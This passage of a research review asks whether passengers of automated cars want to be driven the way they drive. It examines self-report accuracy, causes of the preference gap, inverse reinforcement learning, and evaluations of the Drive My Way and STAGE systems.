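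The errors may also depend on how fast people drive. Useche and colleagues summarise British research by Corbett, who found that fast drivers tended to understate their normal speed and slow drivers to overstate theirs. If people want a car that drives as they think they do, fast drivers would ask for a car that drives slower than they do, and slow drivers for one that drives faster. But a single recording of each driver could produce the same pattern by chance, if some people were driving unusually fast or slowly that day.

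### Can people recognise a replay of their own driving?

At the end of Haselberger and colleagues' simulator experiment, 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised the replay of their own steering. Another 59% had noticed some similarities, and 23% had noticed none.

Participants had also labelled each ride right after it as "passive", "like on rails", "similar to mine" or "sportive". They correctly labelled 48.4% of the replays, compared with 79.9% of the sportive rides, 45.3% of the passive ones and 34.4% of the lane-centred ones.

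People correctly labelled 48.4% of the replays of their own driving, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, but this shows recognition only if they used the label "similar to mine" less often for other rides. Someone who gave every ride that label would get all their own replays right. The published percentages imply that people mislabelled about 47% of the designed rides. If they called all of those rides "similar to mine", they used the label about as often for the designed rides as for their own driving, and showed no recognition. If they spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong labels, they called only 16% of the designed rides similar to their own. The truth is probably closer to 16%, because the passive and lane-centred cars were easy to confuse with each other.

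Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. A gentle driver could call the passive car similar to their own driving, and a sporty driver could call their own replay sportive. People can also recognise a replay for reasons other than style, such as remembering a bend they misjudged. However, the steering was the only part of their own driving that participants could recognise.

People can tell rides apart when the differences are large. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people rode in a car that drove either calmly or dynamically. All of them identified the style correctly when there was a pedestrian, and 25 did when there wasn't. The task was easier because they had only two styles to choose from and had already experienced both.

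Smaller differences can affect people without their noticing. Only 15% of Haselberger and colleagues' participants noticed clear differences in how the cars reacted to oncoming traffic, yet oncoming trucks made participants less relaxed in every car except the passive one, which moved furthest away from them. These passengers would have had trouble telling a carmaker what they wanted, even though their ratings showed it.

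### Why people might prefer the style they think is theirs

In Basu and colleagues' experiment, people usually preferred the ride they thought was most like their own driving. This result has at least three possible explanations.

Self-image is one factor. People have a picture of themselves as drivers, usually flattering, and enjoy a ride that fits it. A man who tailgates but considers himself patient might enjoy a car that keeps its distance.

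Another possible explanation is that passengers enjoy a ride for its own sake and then, because they think well of their own driving, conclude that they drive the same way.

The last is memory. People remember their driving as it felt from the driver's seat, where they knew when the car was about to brake. If the same braking feels harsher to a passenger, an exact copy of their driving will seem rougher than they remember, and a gentler ride will seem more familiar.

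These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Self-image | Liking first | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among people who drive alike, do earlier descriptions of their own driving predict which ride they prefer? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Do people like a ride more if they are told it is their own driving? | Yes, if they believe it | No | No |
| If a ride becomes more pleasant for some unrelated reason, such as a better seat, does it seem more like their own driving? | No | Yes | No |
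| Does the same braking feel milder to people when they are driving? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

Basu and colleagues had some of the data for the first test, because the students had rated their own driving before the experiment. But with 15 people, they could have detected only a very strong relationship between those ratings and the preferred rides.

The students' mistakes went in different directions. When changing lanes with a fast car approaching, or stopping at a light and turning left, several thought they drove more defensively than they did. But on the task where the car in front slowed down, several thought they drove more aggressively than they did. If memory made people's own driving seem milder, all the mistakes should have been in the defensive direction. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because the "defensive" car on that task was slightly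 more aggressive than the average student, so a wrong guess was likely to be an aggressive one. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody could feel the braking.

Participants in Haselberger and colleagues' study often mislabelled replays of their own driving and rated them below the passive and lane-centred rides. The researchers argue that this supports the idea that people prefer the style they believe is theirs, but it shows only that people didn't especially like their own steering. Better evidence would be that people who labelled a ride "similar to mine" rated it higher than people who labelled the same ride differently. The researchers have published the questionnaire responses, so someone could check this.

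### Why it doesn't help to ask about liking and similarity together

Even if that check came out positive, it wouldn't show whether people judged similarity or preference first. Suppose Anna likes a gentle ride because it seems like her own driving, while Ben thinks it is like his own driving because he likes it. Both might rate it 6 out of 7 for similarity and 6 for preference, so researchers couldn't tell from a correlation between the ratings whether people reason like Anna or like Ben.

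Two answers from one person can also agree for reasons unrelated to the ride, such as a good mood or a wish to seem consistent. Crash research shows how much this might matter. *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* found that people's answers about their driving predicted the crashes they reported but not the crashes on record. De Winter and colleagues' much larger sample did show a link with recorded crashes, but the correlation was only .06, compared with .13 for self-reported crashes. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

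The same problem affects any link between perceived similarity and trust in *MAVERIC*, because participants reported both in the same set of surveys about the rides.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could first record people's driving and ask them to describe it. Some weeks later, each person would take two equally gentle rides with different scenery. The researchers would toss a coin to decide which ride to introduce as a replay of the person's own driving and which as a stranger's. Participants would then rate how much they liked each ride, without being asked about similarity. Because the labels are random, a consistent preference for one label would have to come from what people believed about the rides.

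The experiment would need more people than the replay studies have had. If the label changed liking by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 70 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also need to check that people believed the labels. An aggressive driver might not accept that a very gentle ride was their own, so the rides should be only moderately gentle.

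A positive result wouldn't be enough on its own, because people may like a ride out of loyalty once they are told it is theirs. Basu and colleagues never told the students whose driving they were judging, so if self-image explains the original result, people's earlier descriptions of their own driving should also predict which unlabelled rides they prefer. To test whether people judge a ride to be similar to their own driving because they like it, researchers could give a separate group a more comfortable seat for some rides and ask only about similarity. To test the memory explanation, they could have people rate the harshness of a stop while driving and again as passengers in a replay.

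No published study seems to have labelled driving styles in this way. The closest is an experiment with a virtual driver called Bob, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars*. Half of the 111 participants met a Bob whose face, head movements and driving goals, such as comfort or speed, resembled their own. According to the article, this similarity increased trust, as the self-image explanation requires. But the researchers changed Bob's face along with his goals, so the result doesn't show that people care whether a car drives like them.

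### Should a car ask people how they drive?

If a car's settings depend on how its owner drives, the car should measure that driving rather than rely on a questionnaire. Suppose the time gaps that drivers usually keep have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. A questionnaire with a correlation of .24 with the recorded gap would reduce the typical error in predicting someone's gap from 0.5 to 0.49 seconds. Even a correlation of .51 would reduce it only to 0.43 seconds.

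But a description that is wrong about someone's driving could still be right about what they want. If the self-image explanation is correct, a tailgater who calls himself patient is giving the car useful information. If liking comes first, his description won't help much, and asking him after a ride whether it resembled his driving amounts to asking whether he enjoyed it. If the memory explanation is correct, someone who says "I brake gently" is describing how their braking feels to them as a driver, so the car would have to brake more gently than they do to feel the same to them as a passenger.

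So far, there is little evidence that people's descriptions of their own driving style predict which ride they will enjoy. In Haselberger and colleagues' simulator experiment, none of the significant correlations between self-described style and ratings was stronger than .29. Some of them mainly reflected how critical people were of all the rides. For example, people who described themselves as angry drivers found the rides less comfortable whichever style the car used.

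Delmas and colleagues' survey is more encouraging, because the speed people said they would drive helped predict the speed they wanted from the car. However, people gave both answers in the same survey, so they may have based one on the other. Before relying on such answers, a carmaker would have to check them against the speeds people choose when the car is driving them.

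## Why would someone want a gentler ride than they give?

A driver who becomes a passenger can no longer slow the car down, doesn't know when it is about to brake, and gets none of the enjoyment of driving. Any of these changes could make someone want a gentler ride. The preference could also come from mistakes in the recorded drive, or from the simulator most people drove in. Carmakers need to know which causes matter, because some call for a slower car and others only for smoother braking or a warning.

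### Loss of control

In *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed 96 drivers videos filmed from the driver's position, and told half to imagine driving the car and the rest to imagine being passengers. Participants chose how fast they would go, how closely they would follow another car, how small a gap in traffic they would accept and when they would overtake.

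In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) found that participants who imagined being the driver wanted to go an average of 9.97 km/h faster than the car in the video, while those who imagined being a passenger wanted to go 6.32 km/h faster. The difference of 3.65 km/h was statistically significant. The two groups' other choices didn't differ significantly.

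Nobody felt the car move, so the difference in speed must come from the role people imagined. Horswill and McKenna suggest an *illusion of control*, in which people accept more risk when they are in charge because they overestimate how much their control protects them. *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* (2025) links this illusion and general optimism to speeding. But only the illusion would make people want a gentler ride than they give, because someone who expects to be luckier than other people would expect that whether driving or riding.

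The difference is close to the 3 km/h that Delmas and colleagues found in their survey, although people in both studies only imagined the ride. The imagined role had no clear effect on following distance, so it doesn't explain why Shah and colleagues' participants also chose longer gaps to the vehicle in front. But with 48 people in each group, Horswill and McKenna could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.57 standard deviations, the smallest they had an 80% chance of detecting.

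Starkey and Charlton compared drivers and passengers on real roads in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove a rural route of about 180 km, ten rode along it while a research assistant drove, and 14 watched videos of it. Everyone rated how unsafe they felt at the same 13 places. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the people watching videos the highest, but the difference between drivers and passengers wasn't significant (p = .075). The drivers may also have felt safer because they could slow down wherever they felt uneasy, which would have given them a gentler ride. Nobody recorded their speed, so this can't be checked.

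Another road experiment found the opposite of what the illusion of control predicts. Dow, Brennan and Parkinson's *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves* (2018) analysed data from 25 people who sat in the passenger seat of a van on a test track. The van first took two bends at a fixed speed, and participants pressed a brake pedal if they wanted to slow down. Then they got an accelerator as well. The pedals sent beeps to the earphone of the driver, who sped up or slowed down to match. The researchers asked for the highest speed at which participants felt comfortable.

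On the tighter bend, 18 of the 25 people chose a lower speed than the one they had just accepted without complaint, and seven did so on the wider bend. Dow and colleagues compared the chosen speeds with those in an earlier experiment by Tan, whose passengers had no control over the car's speed. On the tighter bend, half of Tan's passengers were uncomfortable by about 81 km/h, whereas half of Dow's participants chose less than 68 km/h. Tan used a different car, though, and Dow's van had a faulty transmission that made it lurch.

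Dow and colleagues think that people became more cautious when they felt responsible for the speed. It's also possible that they put up with more than they liked in the first part, because objecting meant pressing a pedal and ending the run. In that case, the experiment shows little about control, but it does show that passengers who don't object may still be dissatisfied.

To test the effect of control directly, researchers could let people set a car's cruising speed, with and without a pedal that immediately slows it. If loss of control is what makes people want a slower car, they should choose a higher speed when they have the pedal. The effect should be largest for people who like being in charge. Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that such people intend to drive faster and pull out into smaller gaps, so they may have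 more confidence to lose when the car drives itself.

### Loss of anticipation

Drivers know when they are about to brake or turn, so they can brace themselves, while passengers often find out only when the car moves. Motion sickness is the clearest sign that this difference matters. Drivers rarely get it, but 46% of passengers do, according to a survey cited in *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* (2025). *Prevalence and modulating factors of carsickness in the European population* (Metzulat et al., 2025) reports that 30% of 3,999 people surveyed in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden said they had been carsick as adults. How often they got carsick depended on factors including the type of road, where they sat and what they were doing during the ride.

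A better view does not fully explain this difference between drivers and passengers. In *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?*, Rolnick and Lubow (1991) exposed 22 pairs of people to a nauseating rotation. One person in each pair controlled the rotation and the head movements, while the other experienced the same motion without any control. The researchers matched the two for vision, activity and how predictable the motion was, yet the person in control reported significantly fewer symptoms of motion sickness.

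A common explanation for car sickness is that the brain predicts how each movement will feel, and people get sick when the prediction is wrong. A driver's brain has better information for this prediction because the driver decides when to turn the wheel. In *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road*, Reuten, Yunus and colleagues (2024) tried to give passengers some of this information. Fourteen Volvo employees, who had all been motion sick in the past five years, sat in the back of a car with no view outside while a driver accelerated, braked and changed lanes at irregular intervals on a test track. In one session, they got no warning. In the other two, a spoken word or a vibration in the seat signaled what the car would do about a second later.

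Participants rated their sickness from 0 to 10 throughout. The researchers measured the benefit of a warning as

*R* = (*C* − *A*) / (*C* + *A*)

where *C* is the sickness score without warnings and *A* is the score with them. For the vibrations, *R* was 0.26, so sickness was about 40% lower (*A*/*C* = 0.74/1.26 ≈ 0.59). The spoken words gave an *R* of 0.10, or about 18% less sickness, which the paper reports as not significant (p = .085). That seems to be the p-value for a two-sided test, although the researchers had planned a one-sided one. The one-sided value would be about .04, so spoken warnings may well help too.

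The car moved in much the same way in all three sessions, so the warnings made people feel better without a gentler ride. The warnings would probably help less if passengers could see the road and anticipate what was coming.

Passengers who read or look at a phone aren't watching the road, which should make them want a gentler ride. The evidence on this is mixed. In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024), 36 people rode round a test track in an automated car that slowed for bends and signs. Looking away from the road changed neither how comfortable they were nor which way of braking they preferred. Festner (2019), whom Horn and colleagues cite, found that distracted passengers were less comfortable than attentive ones when the car moved too strongly. Both findings could be right, because Horn and colleagues'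 car never braked harder than 1.5 m/s², and at that level seeing the braking coming may not matter much.

Surprise alone doesn't make braking unpleasant. Carlowitz, Madigan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, had 41 people ride in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². People generally preferred the two lower rates, but they accepted the highest one when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly, presumably because they could see why the car had braked. Someone absorbed in a film wouldn't have seen the pedestrian and might have found the hard braking less acceptable.

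If loss of anticipation causes the preference gap, people warned before each manoeuvre should choose a style closer to their own driving. Reuten and colleagues measured sickness, not which style people wanted, so they didn't test this. Warned passengers might feel less sick but still choose the same gentle ride, in which case the gap would need another explanation.

Motion sickness could also be a problem in a car that copied its passenger's driving perfectly. Someone who gets carsick easily may never feel ill at the wheel, so they have no reason to drive in a way that prevents it. Their recorded driving would then not show that they need a gentle ride.

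### Different rewards

People may want different things as passengers than they do as drivers. Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange (2020), in *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun*, interviewed 24 people in Germany about driving and about being a front-seat passenger. Of the 21 who liked driving, 15 said it was fun or that they simply liked it. Only ten liked being a passenger, most often because it was relaxing. A driver may enjoy taking a bend fast, but that doesn't help a passenger who is trying to relax.

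Passengers also have less to gain from speed if they can do something else during the trip. On a 30-kilometre motorway trip, travelling at 110 km/h instead of 120 adds 82 seconds. That might annoy someone who has to watch the road the whole way, but someone watching a film may not care.

Drivers may also be too busy to notice how rough their driving feels. In Horn and colleagues' experiment, people perceived the car's braking and acceleration as weaker when they were looking at something else. If this explains the preference gap, passengers who are reading should tolerate a rougher ride than passengers with nothing to do. If the gap arises because passengers can't anticipate the car's movements, the reverse should be true, so an experiment with stronger braking could distinguish between the two explanations.

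The evidence for different rewards is mostly indirect. In Peng and colleagues' study, sensation seekers found an aggressive drive as natural as a defensive one but less comfortable, as we would expect if they enjoy aggressive driving only when they are doing it. But not everyone enjoys driving more than being driven. In Horn and colleagues' study, 22 of the 36 participants said they preferred being passengers.

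Researchers could test this explanation by asking people how much they enjoy driving, recording how they drive, and letting them choose a driving style as passengers. If the explanation is right, people who love driving should want a larger reduction in speed and acceleration as passengers than people who find driving a chore. If both groups want the same reduction, enjoyment isn't the cause.

Ittner and colleagues' larger survey is harder to interpret. Of 119 people, 88% had felt uncomfortable as a front-seat passenger at least once, not counting motion sickness, and the most common reasons were that the driver followed too closely or drove too fast. But these passengers may have been thinking of drivers more aggressive than themselves. To learn about the preference gap, we would need to know whether they would also be uncomfortable being driven the way they drive.

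### Mistakes the driver never wanted

Basu and colleagues described the idea that a car should borrow its user's style, but added "though not the imperfections". A replay of someone's own driving also copies most of the imperfections, including late braking, so people who dislike the replay don't necessarily want a different style.

Such mistakes can make a person's average driving look more aggressive than they intend, even if they are early as often as they are late. Suppose a driver is doing 50 km/h and means to start braking 65 metres before a red light. The constant deceleration needed to stop in time is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

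| Start of braking | Distance to the light | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds early | 93 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| As intended | 65 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| Two seconds late | 37 m | 2.6 m/s² |

The early and late stops average 1.8 m/s², although the driver was aiming for 1.5. If she wants a car that brakes the way she means to, she will seem to prefer gentler braking than her recorded driving shows. Averaging many of her stops wouldn't remove this bias, because braking late adds more deceleration than braking early takes away.

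Steering wobble, by contrast, tends to average out over several drives. In both cases, the car should carry out the driver's intention better than the driver did.

The way professional chauffeurs brake suggests what better execution looks like. Horn and colleagues recorded one who eased off the accelerator, coasted for about two seconds and then braked gently. They programmed a similar pattern into their car and compared it with the single, steady braking movement common in current driver assistance systems. Both patterns reached a peak deceleration of 1 m/s². More people chose the chauffeur's pattern as their favourite, describing it as gentler and calmer, but they were comfortable with both and seemed to prefer steady braking at stop signs. So once braking is this soft, further refinement may not add much.

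Mistakes can't explain every gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven. MAVERIC's copies of participants' driving had no human steering wobble, yet more than a quarter of the participants preferred a more cautious version. A more complete test would also remove late braking, while keeping each person's usual speeds and following distances. If people still wanted a gentler car, they would be objecting to their own driving style rather than to their mistakes.

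### Simulators and observers

Some of the preference gap may exist only in the laboratory. Haselberger and colleagues warn that people can drive too fast in simulators that don't move, and missing sound may have a similar effect. In *The development, validation, and application of a video-based technique* (1999), which used videos to test drivers' choice of speed, people chose lower speeds when the car was noisier. A quiet simulator could therefore make people drive faster than they normally would.

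But missing sound and motion should also affect people when they are passengers. If 100 km/h looks slow on a screen, they should want the automated car to go faster too, and the two errors would partly cancel out. Awkward pedals and steering are a more serious problem, because they make the recorded drive worse without affecting how the passenger judges it.

Other artefacts make the gap look smaller than it is. People who know researchers are recording them may drive more carefully than usual. If someone who normally drives at 130 km/h does 124 in the experiment and wants the car to do 120, the measured gap is 4 km/h instead of 10. Vasile and colleagues avoided this by recording people without their knowledge, but most simulator studies can't.

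Even a moving simulator has little room to reproduce the slow back-and-forth movements, below about half a cycle per second, that cause the most motion sickness. Passengers may therefore accept a driving style in a simulator that would make them ill on a long journey. *Does the testing environment matter?* investigates this limitation by recreating a road trip in a moving simulator, with 28 people who kept their eyes off the road.

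Researchers could measure how much of the gap is an artefact of the simulator by recording people in their own cars for several weeks, then letting them choose a driving style in a real automated car on the same roads. The gap would disappear if the simulator caused all of it, but that seems unlikely, because people in Delmas and colleagues' survey wanted a slower car without having entered a simulator.

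### Which causes should fade with familiarity?

If people prefer a slower car because they feel powerless, that preference should weaken over time in those who come to trust the car. Ittner and colleagues' survey offers weak evidence for this. Of the people who had felt uncomfortable with a family member or friend driving, 14% said it happened on more than half of those rides. For taxi drivers, the figure was 33%, though it comes from only 18 people. Passengers may feel safer with drivers they know, but the difference could also arise because they can avoid riding with friends who drive badly. Dow and colleagues found no change in the speeds people chose over 12 runs through the bends, but one session on a test track is too short to rule out more gradual change.

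Passengers may also learn to anticipate a car that always brakes the same way. *Computational Model of Motion Sickness* (Wada, 2021) presents a model in which people learn the pattern of a vehicle's movements and use it to predict the next one. This learning should help with routine stops, but a passenger who is reading still won't know when another car is about to cut in.

The other causes shouldn't fade with time. Riding every day doesn't make being driven as much fun as driving, and a mistake in a recording stays until an engineer removes it.

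| Cause | Should it fade? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partly | A way to slow the car down; a cautious start, with more speed later |
| Loss of anticipation | Partly | Warnings; softer braking and cornering, especially for people who read |
| Different rewards | No | A slower or softer ride, depending on what the passenger wants from the trip |
| Driver's mistakes | No | The same style with smoother execution |
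| Artefacts | Not applicable | Better measurements, with no change to the car |

Two people with the same preference gap could therefore need cars that drive differently. Someone who gets carsick might be happy at their usual motorway speed if the car braked softly, while someone who feels powerless might want it to go slower however smoothly it drove. No experiment has measured how much each cause contributes. Researchers could start by letting passengers adjust a car's speed and braking under four conditions, with and without warnings and with and without a pedal that slows the car. Any gap that remained when passengers had both would come from something other than a lack of warning or control.

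## What goes wrong when a car learns from its passenger's own driving?

A car that learns only from recordings of its owner's driving will drive the way the owner does. If the owner wants a gentler ride as a passenger, more recordings won't help, because they all show the owner as a driver. The mathematics of learning from demonstrations shows why this happens and which flaws in someone's driving a car can learn to ignore.

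### How a car learns from recorded drives

Engineers first describe a drive by a list of features, such as its speed, its hardest braking and its closest approach to another vehicle. They then assume that the driver was trying to get a high reward, calculated as a weighted sum of the features:

reward = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

The weights stand for what the driver cares about. Someone who hates harsh braking has a large negative weight on it. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain a popular version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of a drive rises exponentially with its reward:

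probability of a drive = exp(reward) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(reward) over all the drives the person could have made, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A drive with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the models that reproduce the driver's average features, this one requires the fewest other assumptions.

Nobody can list every possible drive, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generates a limited number of feasible drives that start from the same situation as the real one. It then adjusts the weights to make the real drives as probable as possible.

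The simplest form of imitation learning copies a person's actions without using a reward. If training minimises the squared error, the program learns the person's average action in each situation.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. If it imitates the expert, it might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. If it uses inverse reinforcement learning, it might learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and then look for such roads elsewhere.

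The inferred weights may not be the driver's real ones, because many sets of weights can explain the same driving. Even setting them all to zero explains any driving, because it makes every drive equally good. The car can get around this by matching the driver's average features without identifying the true weights. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the match is close, the car earns nearly the same reward as the driver would under any weights up to a certain size.

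That guarantee also covers the weights the same person has as a passenger, so she would enjoy the copy about as much as she would enjoy being driven the way she drives. If she doesn't much like that, she won't much like the copy either.

### Driving at 130, wanting 125

Suppose a woman's reward for travelling at speed *v* on an empty motorway is

reward = *a* × *v* − *b* × *v*²

The first term rewards progress, and the second stands for everything that gets worse with speed, such as noise and danger. The reward is highest at *v* = *a*/(2*b*). When she drives, *a* is 2.6 and *b* is 0.0100, so her best speed is 2.6/0.0200 = 130 km/h. As a passenger she minds speed slightly more, so *b* is 0.0104 and her best speed is 2.6/0.0208 = 125 km/h.

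If she could choose only between 120, 130 and 140 km/h, the model would give these probabilities:

| Speed | Reward when driving | Probability when driving | Reward as a passenger | Probability as a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 169 − 1 = 168 | 21% | 162.24 | 47% |
| 130 km/h | 169 | 58% | 162.24 | 47% |
| 140 km/h | 169 − 1 = 168 | 21% | 160.16 | 6% |

A car that records her driving gets data only from the driving columns.

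When she can choose any speed, the formula gives a bell curve centred on 130 km/h, with a standard deviation of 1/√(2*b*), or 7.1 km/h. If each recording provides one independent speed, the car can average them to estimate her best speed:

| Number of recordings | Typical error as an estimate of how she drives (130) | Typical error as an estimate of what she wants (125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 km/h | 8.7 km/h |
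| 10 | 2.2 km/h | 5.5 km/h |
| 100 | 0.7 km/h | 5.0 km/h |
| 1,000 | 0.2 km/h | 5.0 km/h |

The first ten recordings greatly improve the car's estimate of the speed she wants, but the next 990 hardly improve it. More recordings do keep narrowing the confidence interval around that estimate. If her recorded speeds average 130 km/h, eight recordings are enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude the speed she wants.

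A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. Another woman might drive in exactly the same way and be happy at 130 as a passenger. Both women would produce the same recordings, so no method could use them to tell the two apart.

Inverse reinforcement learning would also carry the error into situations she never drove in. If engineers knew that rain adds 0.0020 to *b*, the car would drive at 2.6/0.0240 = 108 km/h in the rain, while she would want 2.6/0.0248 = 105 km/h.

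A small error may not matter much. Going at 130 km/h instead of 125 lowers her reward as a passenger by only 0.26 units. But the loss grows with the square of the gap, so a gap of 10 km/h would lower her reward by about four times as much.

### Random and systematic errors

The model allows for imperfect driving. It gives poor drives a low probability rather than ruling them out, so the car doesn't have to assume the driver wanted every late correction. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds a number, β, that describes how close the driver's choices are to perfect. Multiplying the rewards in the example by a β of 4 would halve the spread of her speeds to 3.5 km/h and leave the centre at 130 km/h. *MEDIRL* (2019), a system that predicts where drivers look, uses the same kind of model partly because it can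 handle suboptimal and random behaviour.

But the model can handle only *random errors*, which differ from drive to drive and cancel out over many drives. A *systematic error* shifts every drive in the same direction, so the car learns it as if the driver had intended it. The preference gap is a systematic error when engineers use someone's driving as evidence of the ride they want.

In the example, if the car replayed one of the woman's drives at random, she would lose an average of 0.78 units of reward compared with a steady 125 km/h. The scatter around 130 accounts for 0.52 of this loss, and the preference gap for the other 0.26. A car that inferred her reward and held a steady 130 would eliminate only the loss from scatter. So a learned copy should usually give a better ride than a replay.

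Some driving mistakes are systematic. Drivers who often brake late have to brake harder, which raises their average braking force. A car that learned from that average would brake too hard, no matter how many stops it recorded.

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* explicitly excludes drivers whose reward function changes during the demonstrations. This exclusion doesn't cover people who prefer a different driving style as passengers, because their preferences change after the demonstrations, when they are no longer driving.

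The woman's recordings include the ride she wants. The slower half of her trips average 124 km/h, so a car trained only on those would suit her almost perfectly. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods that keep only the best demonstrations, but engineers need a reward to rank the demonstrations. A reward inferred from her own driving would rank the trips closest to 130 km/h highest.

More demonstrations do help with a different weakness of imitation. Small errors can take a car into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. One remedy is to let the car drive and then ask the driver it learned from what they would have done in each situation it got into. If that driver is the car's owner, the answers still describe how the owner would drive.

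Asking the owner to demonstrate the ride they want might not work either. Basu and colleagues doubted that people could do it, and when Vasile and colleagues asked drivers to attempt it on a motorway, the drivers drove much as they normally did.

### Drive My Way

Engineers still build systems on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive. For *Drive My Way*, from March 2026, 30 people each drove 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. They overtook, merged, crossed junctions and reacted to pedestrians and to vehicles cutting in. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving.

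The researchers trained one program to turn a person's questionnaire into a list of numbers and another to do the same with a stretch of their recorded driving. Training made the two lists similar when they came from the same person and different when they didn't. The car could then drive for someone new based on their questionnaire.

An existing model planned a path from camera images, and the personalised part adjusted the planned speed and steering. During training, the program tried several adjustments at a time and got a higher reward the closer its action was to what the driver had done at that moment. The paper calls this "preference alignment", but the program was trained to match the person's driving.

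The researchers trained the system on 25 of the drivers and kept five back. To test it, they sorted all the drivers into groups by how they drove, let the car drive 12 routes with one person's profile, and counted how often its driving fell into that person's group. Ten evaluators also rated how similar the car's driving was to the person's own recordings. The main comparison was with an older method that described each driver only by how they weighed speed against comfort:

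| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 (new) | Driver 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes in the right group, *Drive My Way* | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Routes in the right group, older method | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Similarity out of 10, *Drive My Way* | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Similarity out of 10, older method | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

This is good evidence that the system reproduces a person's style, even for people whose driving it wasn't trained on. The styles also differed clearly. Across all routes, the car averaged 31 km/h with Driver 1's profile and 20 km/h with Driver 2's.

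But no driver rode in a car set to their own style and said whether they liked it. The evaluators only had to compare two drives, which they could do even if they disliked both.

Another of the paper's studies came closer to measuring what people like, perhaps by accident. Five evaluators watched clips of cars driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. They scored how well each car followed its instruction, how efficient, comfortable and smooth it was, and how safe it seemed. Two evaluators always gave their highest scores to the conservative clips, two to the aggressive clips and one to the neutral clips, a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. This held for all three systems they judged, in all four kinds of scenario. When *Drive My Way* overtook, for example, one evaluator gave the conservative version 9.1 and the aggressive version 7.4, while another gave them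 7.7 and 9.3.

The evaluators seem to have rated the clips partly on the kind of driving they like, and they liked different kinds. If they had judged only whether the car followed its instructions, they should have agreed more about which clips were best. The researchers could have learned something about the preference gap by recording how these five people drive.

The system lets passengers adjust the copied driving style by speaking to it. In the merging scenarios, a conservative instruction reduced the average speed with Driver 1's profile from 34 to 32 km/h. A language model proposed settings for each instruction in each scenario, such as the minimum time to collision, and experts revised them. So passengers who know they want a gentler ride can get one, but they have to ask because the car starts from their own driving.

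### STAGE

Liu and colleagues built STAGE, from July 2026, on the premise that riding in an automated car should feel much like driving it yourself.

The researchers told drivers in a simulator to vary their style, for example by waiting at a junction one time and pushing through another time, and recorded their driving. They then trained a program to imitate the recordings, with an extra input for style that the user sets with a slider, from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive).

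To learn what the style values should mean, the program compared pairs of recorded actions, A and B, using this formula:

probability that A is more aggressive than B = exp(*V*ᴀ) / (exp(*V*ᴀ) + exp(*V*ʙ))

*V* is the style value before the researchers rescale it to fit the slider. If A's value is 1 higher than B's, the probability that A is the more aggressive action is 73%. Liu and colleagues call this preference learning because researchers use the same formula to model which of two options people prefer. Here, the researchers used a scoring rule to determine which action was more aggressive, and no passenger expressed a preference at any stage. The rule gave points for speed and use of the accelerator. When another vehicle was within 20 metres, it also gave points for being close to that vehicle and for moving away from the lane line.

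In 20 randomly generated simulator scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92% of the distance on average, compared with 51% for plain imitation. The researchers also tested how well it could match a person's style. They calculated the style value of a human drive from moment to moment, fed those values into the program, and measured the style of the resulting driving. STAGE matched the human's values more closely than a program with three fixed styles did. However, the same part of STAGE both calculated the target values and measured the result, so the test is stronger evidence that the system is self-consistent than that a person would notice the match.

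The slider is useful even if passengers don't want a car to drive as they do, because a user who dislikes a copy of their own driving can move it. However, the researchers acknowledge that people might have to keep adjusting it, since the same setting may produce full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at a junction.

### What a similarity score measures

Suppose engineers work on a car for the woman who drives at 130 km/h and wants 125. Their first version drives at 120, the second at 125 and the third at 130. The similarity score improves with each version and is perfect for the third. But she likes the third no better than the first, because both are 5 km/h away from the speed she wants. Engineers who looked only at the score would replace the second version, which she likes best, with the third.

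If passengers want a car to drive much as they do, its similarity to their own driving is a reasonable stand-in for how much they like its driving. But a similarity score can't show whether they want that. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* cites six examples of evaluation by similarity from work on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead.

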